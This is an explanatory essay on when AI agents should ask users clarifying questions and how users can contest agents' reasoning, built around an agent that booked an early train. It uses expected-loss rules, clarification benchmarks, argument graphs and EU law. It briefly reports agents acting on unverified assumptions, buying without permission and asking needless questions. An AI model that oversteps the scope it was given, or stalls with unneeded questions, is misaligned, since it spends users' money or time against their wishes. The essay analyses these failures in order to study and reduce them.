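The agent that booked the 06:10 could have drawn on what the user asked for, what it remembered, what it does by default, and how the user writes.

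A request always leaves something unspecified. "Get me to my ten o'clock meeting" gives a deadline but not how early to arrive. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

Memory includes earlier messages, past bookings and notes from other conversations. Under that version of the Spec, if it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the assistant should lean toward treating the earlier context as still relevant, while considering how much time has passed. According to the Spec, ChatGPT may also cut the older parts of a long conversation, and the user may not know which parts the model can still access. A user could therefore rely on a correction that ChatGPT has already cut.

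When an agent knows nothing relevant, it uses a default, such as choosing the cheapest seat. A default that suits users in general may not suit this one. Hints from the context can override many defaults in the Spec. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing.

Agents can also draw conclusions from when and how someone writes. A user who sends messages at five in the morning may seem to be an early riser, and one who spells "favour" with a *u* may seem British. These conclusions are the hardest for users to correct, because few people would guess that their spelling had affected a booking.

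### The rule for asking

Suppose the agent can either act on an assumption or ask about it first. Let p be the probability that the assumption is right, L the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. Acting without asking costs nothing if the assumption is right and L if it is wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. Asking costs c either way and, if the answer is reliable, removes the risk. The agent should therefore ask when

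(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

Bansal and colleagues describe earlier research that similarly treats grounding as a choice that depends on the agent's uncertainty about the user's goals and on the benefits and drawbacks of each action.

In the train example, we can measure losses in minutes of the user's time. Reading and answering a question takes one minute, so c = 1. A needlessly early start is as bad as losing half an hour, so L = 30. The threshold is 1 − 1/30, or about 0.967. An agent that is 90% sure the user likes to arrive early should ask, because booking without asking would lose the user three minutes on average. If it is 98% sure, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes, so it should book without asking.

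Four early arrivals are not enough to reach this threshold. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record. If every success rate was equally likely at the outset, the chance of another success after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 5/6, or about 0.83, after four early arrivals, and it takes 28 in a row to reach 29/30. Even then, the estimate is only of the chance that the user will arrive early again. It doesn't show that the user prefers to, because there may have been no later train.

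The rule also depends on what the agent would do with the answer. If the 07:40 is sold out, the agent will book the 06:10 whatever the user prefers, so L is zero and asking is pointless. If p is very low, the agent can assume the opposite without asking. When a mistake in either direction causes a loss of 30, asking is worthwhile only if p is between 1/30 and 29/30.

An answer can be useful more than once. If the user will make ten similar trips and the agent would otherwise repeat its mistake on each, the loss is 300, and the threshold rises to about 0.997. A personal assistant therefore has reason to ask more questions in its first weeks than later, as long as it remembers the answers and the user's preferences don't change.

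### When the premises fail

The simple rule assumes that answers are reliable, but a user may say "yes" without reading the question or may not know the answer. Suppose answers are right with probability r, the agent follows them, and a mistake in either direction causes a loss of L. Asking then has an expected loss of c + (1 − r)L, so it is better than acting without asking only when p < r − c/L. If 95% of answers are right, the threshold in the train example falls from 0.967 to 0.917. An agent that is already 94% sure would gain almost nothing from an answer that is 95% likely to be right.

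The rule also assumes that p is well calibrated, meaning that about 98% of the assumptions the agent rates at 98% are right. Suppose only 90% of them are. The agent never asks, because 0.98 is above the threshold, and it loses three minutes per booking when it could have lost one. Now suppose an agent rates its assumptions at 90% when 99% are right. It always asks and loses one minute per booking when it could have lost 0.3. Underconfidence wastes at most c per decision, whereas overconfidence can waste almost L. If an agent doesn't know how well calibrated it is and L is much larger than c, it should lean toward asking.

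A task usually involves several assumptions. Suppose a trip depends on ten independent ones, each 97% likely to be right. None is worth a question of its own, but the chance that all ten are right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. If each mistake wastes 30 minutes, the expected loss is 10 × 0.03 × 30 = 9 minutes. Ten separate questions would take 10 minutes, but one message listing all ten assumptions would take only three minutes to check, so it is well worth sending. People skim long lists, though, which lowers r.

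Assumptions can also depend on one another. The agent described earlier chose the wrong flights and the wrong hotel because it mistook a business trip for a holiday. Asking "Is this trip for work?" would have settled both choices, so the agent didn't need to ask about layovers and resorts separately.

L depends on whether the action can be undone. If the user will see the booking in time to cancel it for free, a mistake may waste only three minutes. If the ticket is expensive and nonrefundable, the loss may be equivalent to 200 minutes. The table shows how such changes move the threshold.

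| Situation | What changes | Ask if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | L = 30, c = 1 | 0.967 |
| One answer in twenty is wrong | r = 0.95 | 0.917 |
| The user is busy and hates interruptions | c = 10 | 0.667 |
| The ticket can be canceled for free | L = 3 | 0.667 |
| The ticket is expensive and nonrefundable | L = 200 | 0.995 |

The agent can also choose when to ask. It can compare trains, check the calendar and hold a refundable seat without troubling the user, then ask just before the step it cannot undo. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent has to pause only before these actions, it can check its assumptions carefully with few questions.

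These calculations don't apply to permission. If only the travel office can approve the purchase, the agent has to ask the travel office, even if it is certain that the answer will be yes.

### Forms a check can take

Agents can check an assumption in at least four ways, which differ in the effort they take and the mistakes they are likely to catch.

| Form | With the train | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
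| Open question | "How much time do you want before the meeting?" | Takes effort to answer |
| Yes-or-no confirmation | "Do you want to arrive two hours early?" | Easy to approve without thinking |
| Stating the assumption and going ahead | "I'm assuming you like to arrive early, so I'll book the 06:10 at noon" | Silence may mean that the user never saw it |
| User model that the user can edit | A settings page with the entry "Likes to arrive early" | Users may rarely look at it |

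An open question can bring out something the agent had not considered, such as the missing later train. A yes-or-no question tests only the possibility the agent already has in mind. Its wording can also introduce an assumption through accommodation. A user who says "yes" to "Shall I book the early train, since you like to arrive early?" may be agreeing only to the booking.

In *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025) compared question formats that an agent supporting healthy habits could use to learn why a user had not followed through on a goal, such as exercising, and correct its user model. Participants were randomly assigned to one of several dialogue strategies, discussed one such lapse with the agent, and then rated their emotions, the conversation, and how accurate and complete the agent's information was. The results suggest that multiple-choice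 questions may limit how much people explain, so that participants considered the recorded reasons less complete. Open-ended questions let them give more detail but took more time and effort, which may have made the conversation less pleasant.

This study also shows that c includes more than time. A question such as "What factors influenced your decision to skip your workout today?" can make people feel guilty or judged, and "Why do you never take the later train?" might do the same. One of the strategies adapted the laddering interview, in which an interviewer keeps asking "why" to move from a feature of a situation to its consequences and then to the values behind them. In the train example, the user might say that the train arrives early, that this leaves time to reread notes, and that they don't want to look unprepared. After three questions about one ticket, the agent would learn that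 a quiet seat on the 07:40 might do just as well.

Stating an assumption and going ahead can lose less of the user's time than asking. Let p be the probability that the assumption is right, L the minutes lost if a mistake goes uncaught, s the minutes spent reading the notice, and d the probability that the user objects in time if the assumption is wrong. The expected loss is s + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. If p = 0.9, L = 30 and s = 0.2, a user who catches 80% of mistakes loses 0.8 minutes on average, slightly less than the 1 minute a question takes. A user who catches only half loses 1.7 minutes, so the agent should ask. To work as a check, the notice must also arrive while the user can still change the outcome, such as before the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket.

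An agent can signal its uncertainty without using words. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier system that used smoothly changing colors to show how confident it was that it had understood the user. Users can step in when the color shows low confidence, and otherwise the check takes them almost no effort.

Stating an assumption can be a mistake if other people will read the message. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, reports an example from OpenAI's current rules. A user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, having confided in another conversation that she is pregnant. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message, even if it is the reason for the change. If it needs to check whether the pregnancy affects the choice of restaurant, it should ask her privately.

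### User models that people can edit

Researchers call a user model scrutable if the person it describes can inspect and correct it. ChatGPT's list of remembered facts is a simple example. One correction to an editable model applies to many later decisions, so someone who deletes "likes to arrive early" does not have to answer a question about it before every trip. The user can also find mistakes that the agent would never have asked about.

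A list of short facts can omit the conditions under which they hold. The Delft study of healthy habits uses a richer user model, which records the user's reasons and how they relate to activities. Each activity promotes some of the user's values and demotes others, and the context can change these links. For example, arriving early might promote being prepared and demote sleep, and preparation might matter more before a first meeting with a client. The user could correct the condition about client meetings without changing the rest, but could only keep or delete an entry in a list of short facts.

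Editing a list helps only if the agent acts on its contents. A language model may also make assumptions about the user that it never writes down. In 2024, researchers built a dashboard called TalkTuner, which used simple classifiers to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of an open chatbot model. Users could see these estimates during the conversation and change them, which also changed the chatbot's answers. However, these four attributes are broad categories, much less specific than a preference about trains.

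An agent would still need to ask questions even if a settings page displayed its model of the user completely and accurately. Users are unlikely to open that page just before the agent makes a purchase, and a new task may depend on something the model does not yet contain.

### Whether agents ask

Most experiments on clarifying questions concern software, because researchers can test whether the finished program works. Researchers usually remove details from a complete task and let the agent question a simulated user who knows them. *ClarEval* (2026) has a language model rewrite clear coding problems into ambiguous ones, for example by omitting a necessary constraint. The benchmark records each missing detail as a pair, such as "Sort Order" and "Sort in descending order". The agent is instructed to ask questions if the task is ambiguous, so the benchmark tests how well agents ask when told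 to, not whether they would ask without being told.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents real bug reports in full, in a shortened form, and in the shortened form with a simulated user who had read the original. The agents fixed more bugs from the shortened reports when they questioned the user. But they had trouble telling a shortened report from a complete one, so they often did not know when to ask.

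*CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods which let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while another method, ClarifyGPT, asks many unnecessary ones. ClarifyGPT has the model write several programs for the same request and looks for differences in what they do. If one program sorts names in ascending order and another in descending order, the request probably didn't specify the order. ClarifyGPT may ask unnecessary questions because programs can differ in ways the user doesn't care about. It can also miss a necessary question when the model makes the same wrong assumption in every program, because the programs then won't differ on that point.

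*CONTRA* therefore looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behavior and filters out the rest. This matches the principle that a question is pointless if no answer would change the action. In tests with agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each allowed five questions, it had the highest F1 score of the four methods for every agent. F1 combines precision, the share of an agent's questions that were necessary, with recall, the share of necessary questions that it asked:

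F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent with a lower F1 can serve its user better when mistakes are much worse than interruptions. Suppose a task has five necessary questions, and an agent guesses wrong whenever it doesn't ask one of them. One agent asks ten questions, including four of the necessary ones, so its precision is 0.4, its recall 0.8 and its F1 0.53. Another asks three questions, all necessary, for an F1 of 0.75. With a penalty of c = 1 per question and L = 30 per wrong guess, the first agent's total penalty is 10 + 30 = 40 and the second's is 3 + 60 = 63.

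*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests agents that build new software for a simulated client, and separates the questioning from the programming. The agent must inspect the job, the attachments and any existing code before asking about decisions that affect its next step. It should preferably raise one topic per message, and it must not send a general questionnaire. Its instructions also describe what existing code does as "evidence, not proof" of what the client wants from the new version. An agent should likewise treat a user's old train bookings as evidence of what they want now, without assuming they want the same again.

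### Training agents to ask

A question is useful only if the missing information matters and the user can supply it. Someone who reports that a website crashes may know which button they pressed but not which function failed. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies both conditions in software tasks. It measures which kinds of missing information most affect whether the finished code passes its tests, examines what makes a question answerable, and trains models with rewards based on both. The measurement estimates L in the asking rule, and the work on answerability helps keep r high.

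The agent in this study asks all its questions in one turn, before it starts work. That keeps the experiment simple, but many uncertainties appear only later, when the agent reads the code or a test fails. The study also relies on simulated users, who are always available and never annoyed. An agent trained with them may learn to treat interruptions as nearly harmless unless the reward penalizes them.

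### How often a coding agent stops

Anthropic used Claude to classify about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and published data on how often the agent stops to ask questions in real use. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

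An agent may stop for reasons other than doubt about what the user wants. In a related sample, Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), ask for missing passwords or other access (12%), and get approval before an action (11%). Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Perhaps Claude should have asked in some of these cases, but in others it may have had no way of knowing that anything was missing.

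The rise with complexity fits the asking rule, since harder tasks involve more assumptions and larger losses, but it does not show that Claude asked the right questions. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the figures. The data also come from one company's product and end in early 2026.

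Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Experienced users seem to answer fewer confirmations and watch more closely for mistakes. For them, an agent that states its assumptions as it works may be more useful than one that keeps asking for confirmation. Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

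### Developers' rules on clarification and scope

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new text discusses at greater length how to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the different readings when it can. It should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. A new subsection on memories and other context says that models should adapt to what they know about a user without overgeneralizing, and that this knowledge should not override the details of the request. An agent that followed this rule would choose the later train for a user who typed "the later train, please", even if it remembered four early trips.

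The new Spec also lets a user explicitly set aside the principle on controlling and communicating side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets this, and also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The restaurant message arguably has an obvious answer too, because hardly anyone would want an assistant to announce a pregnancy to colleagues. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the rules.

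Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to ask a question and keep working, or make its choices clear and reversible. According to the constitution, a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. This fits the asking rule, because L is large before such an action and the agent can reduce c by doing other work while it waits.

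Both companies also want agents to stay within the scope of what the user has asked for and authorized. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec calls for an agreed scope that covers which subgoals an agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. Agreeing on a scope answers many questions in advance. If a user asks for "any refundable train that gets in by half past nine", the agent can book either the 06:10 or the 07:40 without asking, provided that both tickets are refundable. If only a nonrefundable seat is left, the agent has to ask the user, however confident it is of the answer. The new Spec likewise says that a model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

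## What a reason is and how it can be challenged

An argument consists of a conclusion and the premises someone gives to support it. The agent's premises were that the user likes to arrive early and that the 07:40 is often late. The agent did not state the link between its premises and its conclusion, and such links rarely make a conclusion certain. Logicians call an inference defeasible if new information can overturn it even when all its premises remain true.

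How a user can challenge an argument also depends on how its premises support the conclusion. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linked premises, which support a conclusion only jointly, from convergent ones, each of which is a reason by itself. If the agent's two premises are linked, the user can defeat the argument by refuting either. If they are convergent, a user who shows that the 07:40 is punctual still has to address the preference for early arrivals. The agent's "and" could mean either, so the user may have to ask.

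### Kinds of challenge

The mildest challenge to an argument is a request for support, such as Hamblin's "Why A?". The challenger asks for another argument to support a premise, without denying the premise. An attack gives a reason against some part of the argument. *AKReF* (2025), a system for representing arguments, uses the standard division of attacks into undermining, rebutting and undercutting.

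| Challenge | Target | With the train |
|---|---|---|
| Request for support | A premise, without denying it | "How do you know that the 07:40 is often late?" |
| Undermining | A premise | "It was on time on 29 of the last 30 mornings" |
| Rebutting | The conclusion | "The 07:40 is the one to book, because I need the sleep" |
| Undercutting | The link | "When it's late, it's only five minutes late" |

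The American philosopher John Pollock introduced the idea of undercutting. Pirozelli and colleagues illustrate it with the argument "The lawn is wet, therefore it rained." Someone who replies that the sprinkler ran overnight accepts that the lawn is wet but offers another explanation for it. The reply gives no reason to think that it stayed dry, so it may have rained all the same. An undercutter removes the support for a conclusion, whereas a rebuttal supports the opposite conclusion. (Pirozelli and colleagues call "The lawn isn't wet at all" a rebuttal, but in the usual division it undermines, because it denies the premise.)

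The same remark can attack two arguments in different ways. The agent inferred from four early arrivals that the user likes to arrive early. When the user says "I was only early because there was no later train", the remark undercuts that inference by accepting the early arrivals but giving another explanation for them. The supposed preference is also a premise of the argument for the 06:10, so the remark undermines that argument.

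*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system in which language models cross-examine each other and must label every attack with its type and strategy. Its strategies for undermining include disputing the evidence, showing that a strong claim rests on weak ones, pressing opponents on what they admit they don't know, and objecting that a definition is too broad or too narrow. For example, if the agent counts a one-minute delay as "late", a user could object that its definition is too broad. The undermining strategies also include the objection that a position has unethical consequences, which looks more like an attack on the conclusion, so the labels are not always clear-cut.

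Users also ask contrastive questions, such as "Why the 06:10 train rather than the 07:40?" The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that a good answer has to cite a difference between the two cases. The agent could answer that the 07:40 is late one morning in three. Saying that the 06:10 arrives before ten wouldn't answer the question, because the 07:40 is also due before ten. The answer also depends on which alternative the user names. "Why the 06:10 rather than a train the night before?" calls for an answer about the hotel stay and the evening away from home, while "Why did you book it rather than ask me?" calls for one about whether the agent had permission to book. If the agent never considered the alternative, it should say so instead of making up a comparison afterward.

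### What a speaker takes on by giving a reason

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom argues that someone who asserts a claim allows others to rely on it and accepts a responsibility to show, if properly challenged, that they were entitled to make it. If the agent asserts that the 07:40 is often late, the user can tell a colleague so and refer the colleague's doubts back to the agent. The agent is also committed to what follows from its claim, so it can't recommend the 07:40 for an even tighter connection next week without explaining what has changed.

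Brandom holds that entitlement has a "default and challenge structure", in which speakers count as entitled to a claim until someone gives a reason to doubt it. Without the default, every reason would need another reason, and nobody could finish justifying anything. In Brandom's model, people typically challenge a claim by asserting something incompatible with it, and they need to be entitled to that assertion too. So a user who keeps asking "why?" doesn't oblige the agent to keep answering forever. Speakers can defend a claim by giving further reasons, by citing someone else who is entitled to it, or by pointing to their own reliability as observers. An agent can usually cite someone else by linking to the railway's figures. Pointing to its own reliability is harder, because few users know how reliable their agent is on such matters.

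In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a speaker claims at once that what they say is true, that they are acting rightly in saying it, and that they are sincere. In one of his examples, a professor asks a seminar student to fetch a glass of water. The student can object that the nearest tap is too far away, that professors shouldn't treat students like employees, or that the professor only wants to make the student look bad.

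A user can object to the booking on the same three grounds: "The 07:40 isn't often late", "You shouldn't have bought a ticket without asking", or "You chose it because the booking site pays a commission." The second objection is about permission and doesn't dispute the reasons for choosing the 06:10. Habermas thought argument could settle questions of truth and rightness, but that people can prove their sincerity only by how they behave. Similarly, an agent's assurance that it has given its real reasons is poor evidence that it has.

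### Who bears the burden of proof

Brandom's default works well among people partly because those who make unfounded claims lose credibility. An agent that invents a punctuality figure may lose nothing, and it can produce reasons faster than a user can check them. These are good reasons to give agents less benefit of the doubt than people. But an agent that had to prove every premise before acting would not save users any time.

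In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) put part of the burden on the challenger, who must give grounds for an objection. In their example, a bank refuses someone a loan because of career breaks, and the applicant objects with evidence that an employer encouraged the breaks for training. The applicant would not have known to bring this evidence without learning why the bank refused. Whoever makes a decision therefore has to explain it before demanding grounds for an objection.

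For agents, it seems sensible to put the burden of proof on whoever can find the answer more easily. The agent should already have the punctuality figures, so it should show them when the user asks "Is it really?" Users normally know best what they like, so if the user says "I don't like arriving early", the agent should drop the premise without asking for evidence, despite the four trips. If the user claims that the 07:40 is never late, the agent should look it up, which takes seconds.

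The burden of proof matters most when nobody can find the answer. If no punctuality figures exist, the agent's claim about delays fails, since the agent made the claim and wanted to spend the user's money because of it. The agent also bears the burden of proving that it had permission to buy the ticket.

### Argument graphs

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to work out which arguments survive a dispute by looking only at which ones attack which. An argument graph in this sense is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is the set of attacks between them. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, give the standard definitions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. It defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. The grounded extension, a cautious choice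 of which arguments to accept, comes from starting with nothing and repeatedly collecting whatever the current set defends:

E₀ = ∅, Eₖ₊₁ = {all arguments that Eₖ defends}

The process stops when the set no longer changes. Suppose the dispute about the train contains three arguments:

- *a*: "Book the 06:10, because you like to arrive early."
- *u*: "I was only early on those trips because there was no later train."
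- *t*: "The timetable shows a later train on all four days."

Here *u* attacks *a*, and *t* attacks *u*. Nothing attacks *t*, so E₁ = {*t*}. Since *t* attacks the only attacker of *a*, E₂ = {*t*, *a*}. The set stops growing there, and the agent's argument survives. If the user then adds *s*, "Those later trains were sold out", which attacks *t*, then E₁ = {*s*} and E₂ = {*s*, *u*}, so the user's objection survives and the agent's argument doesn't.

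Grounded extensions can't resolve a simple two-way conflict. If "book the 06:10" and "book the 07:40" attack each other and nothing else attacks either, the grounded extension includes neither. Breaking the tie requires information about which argument is stronger. Han and colleagues give each conflicting document a credibility score and let only the more credible one attack the other. But if two contradictory documents have equal scores, neither attacks the other, so the program can accept both.

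### Scoring arguments with DF-QuAD

Other methods, called gradual semantics, give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. An argument starts with a base score, which reflects how convincing it is by itself. Supporting arguments then raise its strength, and attacking arguments lower it. A common method is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), from 2016. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses it to score arguments written by language models.

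DF-QuAD first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of all the supporters into one number, and does the same for the attackers:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

If there are none, F is 0. Let S be the combined support, T the combined attack and b the base score. The final strength is then

b + (1 − b)(S − T) if S ≥ T, and b − b(T − S) if T > S.

Suppose the claim "The 06:10 is the one to book" has a neutral base score of 0.5. Its supporter, "You like to arrive early", has a strength of 0.8, and its attacker, "You would have to get up at five", has a strength of 0.6. The claim's strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6. An agent that acts on any claim stronger than 0.5 would book the train.

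The user now attacks the supporter with "There was no later train on those trips", which has a strength of 0.5. This lowers the supporter's strength to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The attacker is then stronger than the supporter, so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4, and the agent should not book the train.

Freedman and colleagues prove that such changes never move a claim's score in the wrong direction. An argument counts for the claim if the path between them contains an even number of attacks, and against it if the number is odd. Strengthening or adding an argument against the claim can't raise the claim's score. A user who objects in an ordinary chat has no such guarantee. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, a language model wrongly judged a claim false because of a fallacious attacking argument. Lowering that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 reversed the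 verdict.

The guarantee allows an objection to have no effect. If the 06:10 had a second supporter with a strength of 1, the combined support would be 1 whatever the user said about arriving early. Another gradual semantics, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee, in which the score must change.

An agent could also win under DF-QuAD by listing many weak reasons. Ten supporters at 0.2 combine to 0.89, which outweighs a single attacker at 0.8. Stating a reason of strength 0.8 twice in different words would raise the combined support to 0.96. Pirozelli and colleagues include an optional step that merges such duplicates.

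Sometimes a user accepts a reason but thinks it matters less than the agent does. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) handles this by giving each link a weight that multiplies the strength passing along it. If the user likes to arrive early but cares only half as much on this trip, a weight of 0.5 turns the support of 0.8 into 0.4, and the claim again falls to 0.4. Yin and colleagues also run the calculation backward to find changes to the weights that give a claim the strength someone wants. This makes sense for recommending films, where the weights represent taste, but it would be a bad way to settle a factual question such as whether the 07:40 runs late.

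### Contestable AI

An AI system is contestable if people can challenge its decisions and get mistakes corrected. Leofante and colleagues argue that this requires the system to explain its decisions, the challenger to have grounds, the system to be able to correct its mistakes, and the two to be able to interact. People may contest a single output, the reasoning behind it, or the whole model. In their loan example, the bank lends only to people in continuous employment, which it defines as having a job and no career breaks. An applicant who took parental leave can contest the refusal or how the rule treated that leave, and a regulator can contest the rule for all applicants.

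They argue that computational argumentation, the field that studies argument graphs, suits all four requirements. The graph serves as the explanation, the challenger's grounds become new arguments in it, and recomputing the result can correct the decision. Their title says that contestable AI "needs" such methods, but they don't show that it does. An applicant could contest any of the bank's three simple rules without a graph. They also accept that other logical methods could help with parts of the problem. Their case is stronger when several reasons conflict and no fixed rule settles the decision, as with the two trains.

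Several groups have since built systems of this kind. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago et al., 2026) describes a design in which a language model writes the arguments and a separate program computes which ones to accept. In its medical example, the system recommends a drug because it treats the condition suggested by the symptoms. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, and the program recomputes the graph and may withdraw the recommendation. Language models judge arguments inconsistently, which is one reason to leave the judging to a separate program. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that how well the models ranked the arguments in a debate depended heavily on the debate's length and the order of the arguments.

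*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application that revises its verdict when users change an argument's score with a slider, add supporting or attacking arguments, or type an objection into a chat. The application itself generates at most two layers of arguments, to avoid overloading users. *GroundWork* (2026) lets people and a language model edit a shared graph using a fixed set of operations.

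Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, apply the idea to labeling sensors in heating and cooling equipment, where a wrong label can send a technician to repair a fault that doesn't exist. A reviewer can accept, reject, modify or add arguments before the system saves a label, and the system records these changes. In the software they build on, the agent that writes an argument also scores it, and nobody has calibrated the scores. The software uses a different formula, which gives an isolated argument with a base score of 0 a final strength of 0.5. Reviewers have to reject a worthless argument because a low score doesn't remove its influence.

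Most such corrections affect only the case at hand. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) instead build one general graph for each option and reuse it for every case. They tested this on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, using 360 invented patients and nine treatments. After looking at one patient, they adjusted some scores in one graph and clarified the descriptions of two patient characteristics. Across all patients, the share of recommendations matching the reference answers rose from 80% to 88%.

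The same language model also scored 88% when asked directly for its recommendations, so the corrections only raised the graphs' score to match. The researchers made the corrections themselves and did not test whether clinicians could make them. A mistaken correction would also affect every patient it applied to.

Argument graphs can make a system less accurate. Freedman and colleagues found that their method did about as well as letting the model reason in ordinary text, but when Han and colleagues tested it on predicting the outcomes of debates, it was right about 65% of the time, compared with 74% when they asked a model directly. Han and colleagues' own version reached 78%. It writes arguments from each speaker's point of view and takes the claim's base score from a model's direct estimate instead of a neutral 0.5. Part of the decision therefore depends on a number that a user could change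 but that comes without reasons.

### Turning words into a graph

A language model first has to turn what people write into arguments, links and scores. The calculation is exact, but its result is only as accurate as this translation. Mirsky and colleagues have the same concern about formal systems in general. The table shows what happens in the train example if the model misreads the user's remark that there was no later train.

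| How the model records the remark | Strength of "You like to arrive early" | Strength of booking the 06:10 |
|---|---|---|
| As an attack on "You like to arrive early" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| As an attack on the booking itself | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Not at all | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| As support for "You like to arrive early" | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the last row, the user's objection has made the agent more confident in the booking. The scores matter just as much. If the model records the attack correctly but gives it a strength of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the booking's score stays at 0.52 and the booking goes ahead. Users should therefore be able to set the scores of statements about themselves.

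Models make such mistakes fairly often. Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on 42 short arguments from a textbook. It found the main conclusion in 92.5% of cases and got 81% of the links right. It did poorly on two standard collections of texts, mostly because the scoring required it to mark exactly the same passages as human annotators. The graphs it produced also varied considerably between runs.

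In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a text supports or opposes a given position. GPT-5.2 did best, with 91.9% correct on one collection and 78.0% on another that also included texts with no argument. The models' answers depended on the wording of the prompt, and the models had trouble with implicit criticism. Such criticism is common in conversation. For example, a user who answers the booking with "I do like my sleep" is objecting to it.

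*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) reports that surface wording can also mislead models. When researchers simply asked a model to label the links in debates, 18% of the attacks it found were between two arguments by the same person. People seldom attack their own arguments, so many of these labels were probably wrong. A method that also used the model's internal probabilities reduced the share of same-person attacks to 7%.

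These errors are a good reason to show users the graph. They can correct an objection filed as support, and adding an attack with a button avoids most of the translation. But checking a graph takes time, and Vasileiou and colleagues say it is an open question whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working without the system. It surely would for a single train ticket, since the user can type "book the 07:40". A graph is more likely to be worth the effort when a mistake would be serious or when the same reasoning will decide many cases.

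### Legal rights in the European Union

European law gives people some rights to contest automated decisions and have them explained. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that are made entirely by computer and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When an organization bases such a decision on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human step in, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

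Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the organization that used the system owes the explanation, not the company that built it.

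An amendment has made it less clear when people can start relying on Article 86. The Act still applies generally from August 2, 2026, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte in *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 appears to apply already, because it is not in the chapter that sets out the requirements for high-risk systems. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. An organization might argue that it owes no explanation until then. Neither provision is likely to help someone whose agent has booked the wrong train, because an ordinary ticket rarely has effects that serious.

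## Finding the point where two views part

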